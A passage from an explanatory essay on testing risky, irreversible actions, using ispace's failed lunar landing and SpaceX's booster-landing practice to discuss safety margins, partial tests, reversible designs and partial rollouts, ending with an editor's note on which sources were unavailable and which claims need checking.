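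The company had run many landing simulations. But it had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The change made a previously reasonable filter dangerous. When the site changed, the engineers needed to review every assumption that depended on the terrain, including the largest jump in altitude that the software would accept as valid.

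SpaceX had an advantage in learning to land rocket boosters because it could practise with ones that would otherwise have been thrown away. A booster does its main job in the first few minutes of a flight, when it lifts the upper stage and the customer's satellite. Rocket companies normally let it fall into the sea afterwards. From September 2013, SpaceX used some of these boosters to practise controlled descents, first over open water and later onto a floating platform. Several were destroyed, including two that reached the platform in 2015 and crashed. In December 2015 one touched down intact on land.

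Each attempt was a full-scale test on real hardware, but the loss *L* from a failed landing was small because the company would have lost the booster anyway. Under the permission rule, an action is worth trying if failure would lose almost nothing, even when failure is probable. The same failures would have been unacceptable with a customer's satellite still attached.

Engineers can sometimes run a trial on equipment that is about to be retired, though not on a lunar lander's first mission. If a utility is going to dig up and replace 20 old valves next month, it can try new firmware on them first. Engineers can test a risky database change on a server that they are about to retire. These devices are older than the rest, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on a random sample, but a failure would still justify halting the rollout.

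### Four alternatives

If an action has no bounded version, an operator can widen the safety margin. Suppose a simulation predicts that updating a valve will raise the pressure to 9 bar, and its past predictions have been wrong by up to 3 bar. The operator could restrict the update to valves on pipes rated for at least 16 bar, which leaves a margin of at least 7 bar, more than twice the largest past error.

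Margins protect against the kinds of error that designers expect. Extra fuel wouldn't have saved the ispace lander, because it was descending at less than one metre per second and would have needed more than 80 minutes to cover the last five kilometres. Letting the software accept larger jumps in measured altitude might have saved it, but would also have made the lander more vulnerable to a real sensor failure.

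A team can also run partial tests, such as flying a rangefinder over real cliffs in an aircraft or giving the landing software the altitudes from a map of the actual route. After its second lander also failed, ispace promised more landing sensors, better testing of them and a review by outside experts, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*. Tests of separate parts can still leave a substantial risk. The first lander's rangefinder and filter each worked as designed, but together they caused the failure. Even if the steps of a landing never interfere with one another, five steps that each work 99% of the time will all work only about 95% of the time.

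The best choice is often to redesign the action so that it can be undone. Before deleting a database, an engineer can block all access to it for a month. Any program that tries to use the data during that month will fail, and the engineer can restore access in seconds. An email system can hold each message for a minute before sending it. These delays let people test some of an action's consequences before it becomes irreversible. They require storage and time, and they only postpone the final decision. A program that runs once a year may not fail until after the data are deleted.

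The last option is not to act, or to act on only part of the system. The utility could update 990 valves and leave the old firmware on the ten that supply the hospital and the dialysis clinic. It would then have to maintain two versions, and those ten valves might go without a security fix. Similarly, ispace could have kept the landing site that its engineers had already reviewed, or postponed the landing until they did the same review for the new one.

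<!-- Note for the editor: S3 is struck and unused. The refusal of the Article 60 page said not to look for it under another address, and the Council copy is the same text at another address. The section therefore gives no figure for how long an Article 60 test may last and does not say which of its conditions Article 60a leaves out. No supplied page covers the SpaceX tests, the European Medicines Agency guidance or the monkey dose of TGN1412; these come from general knowledge and need checking. -->
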